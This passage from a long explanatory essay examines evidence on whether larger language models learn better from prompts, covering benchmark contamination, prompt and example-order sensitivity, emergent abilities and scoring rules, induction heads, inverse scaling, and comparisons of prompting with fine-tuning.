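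The differences come from how each developer handled its data, and the study did not vary model size. Leaks like these most distort comparisons between developers, such as a chart that places every released model on one line. They distort comparisons within a series like the eight GPT-3 models less, because those models all trained on text from the same mixture.

Post-training can also expose models to benchmark tests. On 9 of 63 command-line tasks, the output of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro included rules that were in the benchmark's hidden tests but not in the instructions. Its predecessor's output did so on one task. On 89 programming tasks, the newer model solved 83.8% in their original form and 68.0% after small changes to the requirements or starting code.

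### Prompts chosen with hidden labels

The second charge is that few-shot results can depend on more than a few labelled examples. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that OpenAI had used larger labelled sets to choose its prompts. They call this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the tester has only the handful of examples in the prompt and must use those same examples to choose the wording.

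To see how much this matters, they tested nine models, from 82 million parameters up to the largest GPT-3, on 41 kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces. Each kind had up to 16 prompt wordings, and the tester had five examples to help choose one. One way to choose is cross-validation, which puts four examples in the prompt, measures the probability the model gives to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeats this with each example left out in turn.

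The wordings chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the wording that did best on held-out data, and recovered only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. Models with the best wording often beat larger models whose wording the testers had chosen from five examples, so on these tasks using a better wording could improve scores as much as using a larger model.

Choosing a prompt wording did not get easier with larger models. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, cross-validation picked the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. About one time in twenty, its pick did roughly 40% worse than the average wording. Perez and colleagues suggested that choosing well may require more validation data for larger models.

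Supporters of scale can fairly answer that careful prompting also helps small models, so it need not make the curve steeper. But this doesn't make the comparison with fine-tuning fair. Perez and colleagues argue that a few-shot result with a tuned prompt should be compared with a model trained on all the labels involved, including those used to pick the prompt. By that standard, some of the few-shot results in the GPT-3 paper were compared with baselines that were too weak.

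### Example order and answer bias

Even with the wording fixed, the order of the examples can greatly change accuracy. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to label others. Accuracy ranged from 54%, about chance, to 93%, depending only on the order of the four reviews.

They traced the instability to three biases: the model favours answers that are frequent in the prompt, answers that appear near its end, and words that are common in the pretraining text. With three positive reviews followed by one negative in the prompt, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On a test with 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

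The remedy is to measure the bias and divide it out. The tester replaces the review with "N/A", for which an unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%. In one case the model gave "Positive" 61.8%. Suppose it now gives a real review 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". Dividing by the "N/A" values gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the corrected label is negative. This method resembles the correction that OpenAI applied to three datasets, and it needs no extra labels. It raised accuracy by up to 30 points, so some low few-shot scores reflected a skewed threshold more than a lack of skill.

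Whether these effects shrink with size depends on the task. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested up to 24 orders of four examples on models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. The table gives the results for film reviews (SST-2) and for telling subjective from objective sentences (Subj). Guessing gives about 50% on both tasks. The spread is one standard deviation.

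| Model size (parameters) | SST-2 accuracy (%) | SST-2 spread | Subj accuracy (%) | Subj spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 58.9 | 7.8 | 52.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 billion | 61.0 | 13.2 | 54.4 | 7.9 |
| 0.8 billion | 74.5 | 10.3 | 56.4 | 9.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.8 | 10.8 | 59.7 | 10.4 |
| 2.7 billion | 78.0 | 10.7 | 49.1 | 2.9 |
| 175 billion | 93.9 | 0.6 | 71.2 | 7.3 |

The order of the few-shot examples has little effect on accuracy when a model is guessing or has almost mastered the task, but a large effect in between. The largest model's accuracy is steady on film reviews because it is close to the 95% that a fine-tuned model reaches. It is unsteady on Subj, where the model still has much more room to improve.

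Prompt order also changes the apparent effect of scale. With random orders, the 175-billion-parameter model beat the 0.3-billion one on film reviews by 33 points. With its best orders, the small model reached 85.5%, which cuts the gap to about 8 points. On this task, much of the apparent gain in skill was a gain in robustness to bad prompts, which is a different benefit, though useful to anyone who writes prompts by hand. Testers also can't find a good order on one model and reuse it on another, because the ranking of orders for the 2.7-billion-parameter model had almost no correlation (0.05) with the ranking for the largest.

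Accuracy varies much less with the prompt in later models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested open models of 0.5 billion to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano, with 8 to 28 examples in each prompt. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged about 2.0 points when the order of the examples changed and 2.3 when the examples themselves changed. Larger models tended to vary a little less. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the standard deviation fell from 2.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.2 at 7 billion. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 varied more than the 1-billion version, and GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order than most of the open models.

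Even with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten random example orders scores about 6 points above the worst, enough to reverse many published rankings. Li and colleagues found that a tester can usually identify a near-best order, but needs about 250 labelled examples. Perez and colleagues had objected to this same hidden need for labelled examples.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

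On some tasks, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, then jump to doing well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' curve would not have predicted it.

Much of their evidence came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. On its arithmetic task, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. Unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian followed a similar pattern. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the BIG-bench team proposed measuring both linearity, which is how steadily performance improves with size, and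 breakthroughness, which is the extent to which success appears only beyond some critical size.

GPT-3 did no better than chance on WiC, a word-sense test. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's left-to-right design was to blame and suggested training a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM, which had the same left-to-right design but about eight times GPT-3's training compute, later scored well above chance. WiC then became the favourite example of people who trust in scale.

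GPT-3's arithmetic results contain an even sharper jump. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit sums and subtractions about half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time. The 175-billion-parameter model solved all of the two-digit sums, 80% of three-digit sums and 94% of three-digit subtractions. Memorisation can't account for this, because Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17. The model also made errors such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating.

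### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all k tokens right is p^k. The table shows the effect on a ten-token answer.

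| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

When a model's per-token accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.80, its exact-match score on a ten-token answer is still only 0.11. The smaller step from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts that score to 0.60, so on a chart the ability seems to appear suddenly. The choice of model sizes can exaggerate the effect. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so even a steady rise over that range would look like a single jump.

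Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual improvement, and they checked six of the BIG-bench tasks. The loss on the correct answers fell steadily even among small models whose scores were stuck near chance. This supports Schaeffer's argument, but it also counts in favour of scale, because it means that even the small models were improving with scale. Schaeffer's argument is strongest against the claim that abilities arrive unpredictably, and much weaker as evidence that larger models aren't better.

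### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues thought that scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where the model doesn't have to write a long answer. But multiple-choice tasks that count only the model's most probable option are also scored all-or-nothing, which weakens their argument. If the probability of the right answer rises from 10% to 28% while that of a wrong one stays at 30%, the model scores zero on that question both times.

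The arithmetic results are harder to attribute to scoring alone. Suppose a three-digit sum takes three independent steps. To go from under 10% to 80% accuracy on whole sums, a model must improve from under 46% to 93% on each step. Partial credit would make the curve less steep, but the largest model would still be at least twice as accurate per step as the next largest.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. Some of the remaining jumps appear when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, and the runs split into two groups instead of clustering around their average. That average can therefore rise smoothly even though each model acquires the skill abruptly. The survey also reports sudden reorganisations inside models, which no scoring rule could produce.

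For many uses, the all-or-nothing score is also the right one. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a nearly correct sum is still wrong. A smooth measure is better for forecasting, but only if the forecaster can convert it into the score that matters. For example, if accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.85, exact match on a ten-token answer should rise from 0.11 to 0.20. But for a task such as fixing a bug in a large program, nobody knows how many steps must go right, or whether a model can recover from a wrong one.

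## Do larger models learn better from examples in the prompt?

Examples in the prompt raised the smallest GPT-3 model's SuperGLUE score by 9.6 points and the largest one's by 15. A gain like this may grow with model size because of task recognition, where the examples help a model recognise which known task to do, or task learning, where the model works out a new rule from them. Only task learning would show that larger models are better learners.

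Someone who has read thousands of film reviews needs only a glance at a few marked "positive" and "negative" to know what to do with the next one, and would manage even if some of the marks were wrong. If the marks were "foo" and "bar", the same reader would have to study which reviews got which mark. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, put the difference into a formula. For a model that only recognises tasks,

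P(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)) = P(y | x, {x₁, …, x_K}, {y₁, …, y_K})

A model that ignores which label belongs to which input makes the same prediction for a new input whether it sees labelled examples or the same inputs and labels unpaired. Researchers can therefore test for task learning by changing the labels in the prompt and scoring the answers as usual.

| Labels in the prompt | Label on "The jokes fall flat and the plot drags" | If the model only recognises the task | If the model learns from the pairs |
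|---|---|---|---|
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by coin toss | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls towards chance |
| Flipped | "positive" | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls below chance |
| Meaningless | "foo" | Accuracy falls to chance | Accuracy stays the same |

### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters on prompts containing 16 examples with random labels. Its 26 datasets covered tasks such as sentiment, paraphrase, hate speech and question answering. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Models could also benefit from prompts in which every label was wrong. With these, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept 97% of the improvement that correct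 examples gave it on multiple-choice tasks, though it lost nearly 10% on classification.

Other changes lowered scores more. When the team replaced the example inputs with random sentences from an unrelated source, most models lost 3 to 16 points. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing the model the subject matter, the possible answers and the format. A model can learn these from a few examples, which would explain why scores rose little beyond eight examples.

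Taken alone, these results suggest that few-shot prompting is almost entirely task recognition, but they are weak evidence about scale. GPT-3 was the only model above 13 billion parameters, and the team could afford to test it on only six of the datasets. The model could also have seen the tasks many times in web text, so there was little for it to learn from the examples in the prompt.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

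*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), by a team at Google, used harsher tests, with 16 examples per class in each prompt. When the team flipped every label in the examples, small models kept answering as if the labels had not been flipped, and their accuracy hardly fell. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. A model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would have fallen to 9.7%.

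Parameter count alone does not explain the difference. With every label flipped, even the largest GPT-3 fell only to about 50%, so the examples cancelled out its prior knowledge but did not reverse its answers. Text-davinci-002 had further training, and OpenAI had not published its size. Google's PaLM gives a cleaner comparison, because its versions with 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters shared the same training data. The lowest accuracy of any PaLM model on flipped labels was 31%, well below chance.

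When meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" replaced the real ones, small models lost much of their accuracy and large models lost little. On the inference test RTE, the two smaller PaLM models scored about the same as guessing, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored well above it. On easier tasks, such as classifying film reviews, even small models beat guessing. Extra examples also helped large models more than small ones.

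Pan and colleagues measured task recognition and task learning across 16 classification datasets and three families of base models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They measured task recognition with random labels. To measure task learning, they used numbers as labels, removed all instructions from the prompt, and randomly reassigned the numbers to classes for every question, so that a model could not rely on "0" tending to mean "negative". Accuracy with random labels was roughly flat across model sizes and numbers of examples, and even the smallest GPT-3 beat guessing by about 10 points with only eight examples. Accuracy with number labels rose steeply with model size. The largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT needed only 16 examples to match their own scores with ordinary labels.

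This explains much of the disagreement with Min and colleagues, who had mostly tested models of up to 13 billion parameters with 16 examples. Pan and colleagues also found little difference between correct and random labels in small models with few examples, but the difference grew as they increased model size and the number of examples. The extra gain in large models thus came from task learning. The trend was weaker on sentence inference, the harder task, than on sentiment.

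Learning that "0" marks negative reviews is still a modest kind of learning, because the model has already learned to recognize negative reviews and only has to connect that concept to a new label. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might map the pattern in the examples back to a concept from pretraining, which would make the result an advanced form of task recognition.

In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining. Stronger competition went with worse in-context learning, so the abilities may interfere with each other. The team also combined two small models, which together outperformed a larger model with more than twice the parameters. Some of what a larger model gains from examples may therefore be available without more scale.

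### Rules invented for the test

A stricter test uses rules that no prior knowledge could supply. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 rules for turning one eight-bit string into another, such as reversing the string, flipping every bit, or filling it with whichever bit is more common. They replaced 0 and 1 with two randomly chosen digits and left out the arrow that usually separates input from output. After up to 128 examples, the model had to produce all eight digits of the answer for a new string. Since there are only 256 eight-bit strings, 128 examples cover half of all possible inputs.

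They tested base models of different sizes from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all trained on the same 36 trillion tokens. The GPT-3 experiment also varied size while keeping the amount of text constant. They also tested Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next nucleotide in DNA sequences, and wrote the bits as letters of the genetic alphabet for those models.

| Base model | Parameters | 1 example (%) | 16 examples (%) | 128 examples (%) | Gain from 1 to 128 (points) |
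|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 13.4 | 16.1 | 23.6 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 13.1 | 16.6 | 28.5 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 13.5 | 18.4 | 29.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 13.5 | 20.6 | 32.2 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 14.0 | 22.9 | 33.8 | 19.8 |
| Evo2 | 1 billion | 13.1 | 22.0 | 30.8 | 17.7 |
| Evo2 | 7 billion | 14.5 | 25.2 | 41.0 | 26.5 |
| Evo2 | 40 billion | 15.0 | 26.4 | 41.1 | 26.1 |

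All five Qwen3 models score about the same with one example, but the largest gains nearly twice as much from further examples as the smallest. With standard errors of around three points, the results for neighbouring sizes overlap, but the trend across the family is clear. This is better evidence than GPT-3's SuperGLUE scores that larger models learn more from a prompt, because prior knowledge of the tasks cannot explain the larger gains.

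The benefit levels off, at least on DNA. With 128 examples in the prompt, Evo2 improved by 10 points between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but barely improved from 7 billion to 40 billion, even though the 40-billion version was also trained on almost four times as much data as the 7-billion version.

Even the largest Qwen3 model failed about two thirds of the time, and it did worse the more input bits affected the answer. After 128 examples, it copied a string unchanged in only one of eight trials. Yet Qwen3 base models learn copying easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples, and their scores rose sharply whenever the bits were written as 0s and 1s. Familiar formatting thus matters a great deal even for a rule as simple as copying, which makes it harder to tell learning a task from recognising one.

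Examples in the prompt improve small models only modestly on ordinary benchmarks. *Small Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared zero-shot and five-shot scores on eight tasks for models of up to 5 billion parameters. Five examples raised accuracy by 2.1% on average. The gain tended to grow with model size and was largest for Google's Gemma 2, at 4.8%. Examples helped almost every model on the science questions of ARC-Challenge but hardly any on the common-sense test PIQA. Some of the smallest models did worse with examples than without.

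### Induction heads

One explanation of how models use examples comes from Anthropic. Transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, contain attention heads, which look back over earlier tokens and copy information from them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text. If token A came before token B earlier and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely.

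The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

1. A head in an early layer attaches to each token a record of the token just before it, so that "sat" carries the information that "cat" came before it.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head in a later layer searches for a token whose record contains "cat". It finds "sat" and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

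The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models also have heads that use a looser version, which matches similar items instead of identical ones. Such a head could label a film review by finding a similar earlier review and copying its label.

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models during training. Induction heads formed early, and at the same time the models became much better at using context. One-layer models, which cannot form these heads, showed no such jump until the team changed the architecture to make induction possible. In small models, removing the heads sharply reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational, and the team acknowledges that other mechanisms may matter more above some size.

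### A score that hardly changes with size

To measure in-context learning on ordinary text, Olsson and colleagues subtracted a model's average loss on the 50th token of a passage from its average loss on the 500th. The result is negative because later tokens are easier to predict. A larger drop means that the model makes better use of the text in between. After a jump early in training, this score was about the same for all their models, from those with two layers to one with 13 billion parameters. Choosing positions other than 50 and 500 made little difference. The larger models predicted better at every position, but most of their lead appeared within the first ten tokens.

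This need not contradict GPT-3's widening few-shot gain, because the two measures can differ for several reasons. One is that loss is a logarithm, whereas accuracy is a percentage. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 4.0 to 3.6 between the two positions and a large model's falls from 2.5 to 2.1, so that both have a score of −0.4. The probability of a typical correct token rises from 1.8% to 2.7% in the small model, a gain of about one percentage point, and from 8.2% to 12.2% in the large model, a gain of four. Equal drops in loss can therefore come with very unequal gains in accuracy.

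The score also averages over all kinds of text, and few passages require the reader to infer a new rule. An ability that matters for one token in a thousand could improve greatly while barely changing the average. Finally, the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and GPT-3's success on the words with inserted punctuation more than doubled above that size.

The constant score is evidence against reading GPT-3's results as showing that larger models learn more from a long context. On everyday text, a larger model starts with better predictions than a small one, and a long context lowers the loss of both by a similar amount.

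In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested whether strengthening induction heads raises few-shot scores, using models of 0.13 billion, 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. They trained some on ordinary text and others on the same text mixed with strings of 20 random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself. At each size, every recipe used the same amount of compute. The copied strings increased the activity of the induction heads but made no clear difference to the average few-shot score on 14 standard benchmarks. On 19 simple tasks such as capitalising a word, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text did best.

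Removing the 2% of heads in each layer with the strongest induction behaviour still lowered that model's score on the simple tasks by 19.5%, while removing the same number of random heads lowered it by 4.0%. So a model needs induction heads to learn from examples, but making them more active does not make it a better learner. Increasing the size of these models also helped little. Those trained on ordinary text averaged 22.7 on the standard benchmarks at 0.13 billion parameters and 24.2 at 1 billion, even though parameters and training text both increased nearly eightfold.

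### Fading with longer training

More pretraining can mean more training steps as well as a bigger model, and extra steps sometimes destroy in-context learning. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed this with small transformers trained on images of handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained eight labelled images followed by a ninth for the model to label. The model could look for a matching character among the eight and copy its label, or memorise the labels, because each character always had the same label in training.

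To find out which method a model was using, Singh and colleagues tested it on sequences where two characters were labelled 0 and 1, with the labels reassigned each time. Memorised labels don't help on this test, and guessing scores 50%. Models became good at the test and then gradually got worse as they switched to memorising, while their training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same setup saw no decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, whereas Singh's team ran most of their experiments for 50 million.

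Larger models also lost the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Deeper models lost it about as fast as shallower ones, and an 18-layer model peaked lower than a 12-layer one. Increasing the number of different characters slowed the decline, as did making some characters common and many rare, like words in natural language. A penalty on large weights during training appeared to stop the decline altogether.

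The experiment shows that a model can lose its ability to learn from the prompt even as its loss falls, but it is doubtful how far this applies to language models. Natural text has a huge variety of rare items, and that kind of variety slowed the fading in the experiment. In Olsson's models, the in-context learning score stayed about the same after long further training. The smallest Qwen3 model is a more extreme case, with 60,000 training tokens per parameter, 3,000 times the Chinchilla ratio. It was also the only model in its family that did not reliably beat guessing the most common output on the bitstring rules. Its small size could explain that as easily as its long training, and separating the two would take models of one size trained for different lengths of time.

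### When habit overrides the prompt

On some tasks, larger models do worse. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks and gave prizes to 11 of the 99 entries. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose pretraining compute ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. People found the tasks easy, and crowd workers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time on every one.

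Several of the tasks set the prompt against something the model had learned in pretraining:

- In Memo Trap, the prompt asks for a quotation ending in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models are more likely to finish with "fonder".
- In Redefine, the prompt says that π now means 462 and asks for its first digit. Larger models tend to answer 3.
- In Resisting Correction, the model has to repeat a sentence that contains a mistake. Larger models more often correct the mistake.

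These results seem to conflict with the flipped-label study, where it was the larger models that set aside what they had learned, but the prompts differ in how much evidence they offer. The flipped-label prompts contained 16 examples for each label, all contradicting the model's habits. Memo Trap and Redefine give an instruction with no examples. Resisting Correction gives examples, but they are ordinary sentences copied correctly, so they fit both "copy exactly" and "write correct English".

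*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) supports this explanation. It tested larger models on the same 11 tasks, and on six of them accuracy fell and then recovered as model size increased. With one worked example in the prompt, accuracy on every task either followed this U shape or stayed flat. The largest models seem able to follow an unusual instruction once an example shows what it means. But size alone did not always solve the problem, since GPT-4 did worse than chance on Memo Trap and worse than every GPT-3 model.

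In two other prize-winning tasks, the examples misled the models. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was a good decision. A 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 is a bad bet, even if the player happens to win, because it loses $89 on average. In the examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so the outcome predicts the right answer as well as the odds do. In the final question, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. Larger models more often judge this last bet by its outcome, as one would expect if they pick up patterns in the prompt more readily. Learning more from examples therefore lowers a score when the examples suggest the wrong rule.

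Newer work has found more cases of inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems in standard benchmarks on which larger open models do worse than smaller ones. These problems make up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. On them, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48% to 68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41% to 54%. Choosing problems on which large models do badly makes a large gap almost inevitable, so the size of the effect is less impressive than it looks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the idea to reasoning length, with tasks on which models become less accurate when they reason longer before answering.

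### The few-shot gain after instruction tuning

Most people now use instruction-tuned models, and instruction tuning changes what examples in a prompt can add. The Google team compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning. Flan-PaLM did better when the labels were "foo" and "bar". The 8-billion-parameter version improved by 9.6 points and almost caught up with the untuned 62-billion-parameter model. But when every label was flipped, no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance, so none of them learned to reverse its answers. The team concluded that instruction tuning makes a model better at learning from examples but strengthens its reliance on prior knowledge even more.

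Other experiments support this conclusion. Min and colleagues tested MetaICL, a model trained on many tasks with examples in the prompt. Random labels lowered its score by at most 0.9 points, a smaller drop than almost any other model had, so the extra training had taught it to use the format of the examples and largely ignore their labels. McKenzie and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI models with further training were worse than base models at repeating a sentence with a mistake in it.

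Given these results, comparing models by few-shot gain is misleading when one of them is instruction-tuned. A base model needs examples partly to find out what the user wants, but a tuned model can get that from an instruction, as T0 did when it matched few-shot GPT-3. A tuned model's few-shot gain can therefore shrink because its zero-shot score has risen, even while it gets better at learning from examples, as Flan-PaLM did.

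The examples still have to supply whatever the instruction leaves out, such as Walmart's own rules for sorting its survey comments. A fair test of whether a current model learns from its prompt would leave rules like these out of the instruction but state everything else there, then compare the model's performance with correct and random labels. It would also need to check whether the model follows labels that contradict what it learned in training, because Flan-PaLM did this less well than its base model.

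## Can a prompted general model match a system trained for the task?

A model can learn well from its prompt and still perform worse than a system fine-tuned for the task. In 2020, GPT-3 beat a few such systems and lost to most. But it also differed from them in size, design, training text and the number of labeled examples used, so we can't tell from those results how much of each win or loss came from prompting.

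### What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison of prompting with fine-tuning is fair if both start from the same underlying model, use the same labelled examples and get similar effort from the tester. Few comparisons meet all these conditions. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that earlier work had concluded that prompting gives better results outside the training data by comparing a prompted GPT-3 with a tuned model of 350 million parameters. GPT-3 is 500 times that size, so size alone may explain its better results.

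Labels are easy to miscount. A tester who searches 10,000 labelled examples for the best five to put in each prompt is using 10,000 labels. Effort is harder still to compare, because it goes into prompt wordings on one side and training settings on the other. Ghosh and colleagues complain that one study favourable to prompting made only a single pass through the data when it fine-tuned. In their own experiments on artificial languages, they let tuning run for up to 50 passes, repeated the examples in the prompt up to 16 times, and kept the best result for each method. (Repeating the examples more than once made prompted models worse.)

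Ghosh and colleagues measured how reliably a model gives valid strings a lower loss than strings with one error, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Low loss alone didn't show that a model had learned the grammar, because as models saw more strings from a language, their loss fell on slightly corrupted strings as well as valid ones. With 512 strings to train on, every tuned model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model beat a 12-billion-parameter one. Given equal numbers of strings, most models did better tuned than prompted.

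### One model, two methods

Mosbach and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ordinary language tasks. They used seven models from Meta's OPT family, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same text. For each task they drew 16 labelled examples and compared putting them in the prompt with training on them, then repeated this with nine other draws. They tuned with a pattern, as PET does, using "Yes" and "No" as the words for the two labels.

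The tuned and prompted models learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they scored about the same on new examples from the same dataset. The gap was larger on a test built to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" uses the same words as "The actor paid the doctor" but doesn't imply it. The table shows how many points higher the tuned model scored than the prompted model of the same size, for two training datasets.

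| Parameters | Tuning's lead after RTE | Tuning's lead after MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Small models mostly fail this test with either method, so the two perform similarly. Tuning is clearly better for mid-sized models, but prompting has caught up at 30 billion parameters. This seems to partly support scale, and post-training can't explain it because these are base models. However, only a little over half of the catching up on RTE between 13 and 30 billion parameters came from improvement in the prompted model, which gained about 7 points while the tuned one lost about 5. On MNLI, only 4 of the 10 prompted runs at the largest size did well.

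The tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model did slightly better on the shortcut test than the prompted 30-billion one, so in this experiment a short training run on 16 labels helped more than a fourfold increase in size. The tuned models could also use more labels. Thirty-two RTE examples don't fit in OPT's context window, but Mosbach's team trained on up to 128, and the larger models kept improving on the shortcut test with more labels.

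### Thousands of examples in one prompt

Longer context windows have weakened that last argument. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts containing more than 2,000 labelled examples. The classification datasets have between 6 and 151 categories; one contains bank customers' messages labelled with 77 types, such as a failed top-up or a stolen card. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points for a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that accepts 80,000 tokens.

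Ten examples can't cover all 77 categories, so much of this gain probably comes from showing the model more of them. Bertsch and colleagues think the model mainly looks up the examples closest to the question, and one of their experiments supports this. Accuracy barely changed when they altered the model so that the examples could hardly influence one another and only the question could draw on all of them.

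They also tuned Llama 2 on the same datasets. With few labeled examples, prompting generally beat LoRA, and on most datasets LoRA never caught up. Updating all the weights gave the best results on most datasets, but only with far more examples than fit in the context window. On the dataset with 151 categories, neither kind of tuning beat prompting with the same number of labeled examples.

This seems to contradict Mosbach's results, but the tasks and the tuning method were different. Mosbach's tasks had two answers, and the tuned model kept its original last layer. Bertsch and colleagues gave the model a new last layer with one output per category, though they copied its starting values from the old one. They suspect that a layer with many outputs needs more data to train. A tuning method that made better use of the original layer might have improved the results.

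More examples also made prompting less sensitive to the order and choice of examples. Shuffling the examples changed fewer than half as many answers with 1,000 examples as with 10. Picking the most similar examples for each bank message, instead of random ones, raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one example in the prompt but by only 4.9 with 1,500. However, sorting 1,169 examples by category still lowered accuracy by 25.7 points.

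Strong models seem to need fewer examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 improved at first on the 151 categories but levelled off early, and part of the improvement came from no longer inventing category names. *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (2022) reported that prompting performance levels off at 100 to 300 labels if the tester chooses well which examples to label. It also found that prompting beat fine-tuning at such small counts, but some of its prompted models were as large as 175 billion parameters, so it did not compare the two methods on the same model.

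### Using a fact in a new direction

Users might want more from a model than accurate classification of similar texts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model can do with the information it gets. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either as training data or all together in the prompt, and tested it on what follows from those facts. They also list Agarwal and colleagues (2024) among several teams that found gains from hundreds or thousands of examples on hard tasks.

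In one dataset, the sentences name a fictional celebrity and then describe that person, for instance as the director of a certain film. The test names the film and asks for the director. The model was almost always right with the whole dataset in its prompt, but almost always wrong after ordinary fine-tuning, because it then preferred names that had been prediction targets in training, whatever the question. Prompting had a smaller advantage on reversed comparisons in a simpler dataset with made-up words ("femp are more dangerous than glon"). It was again much stronger on simple logical arguments, such as combining "all glon are yomp" with "all troff are glon".

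Neither method handled every case. When the only fact in the data about a kind of thing was the larger group it belonged to, the prompted model was hardly better than the tuned one at inferring other facts about it.

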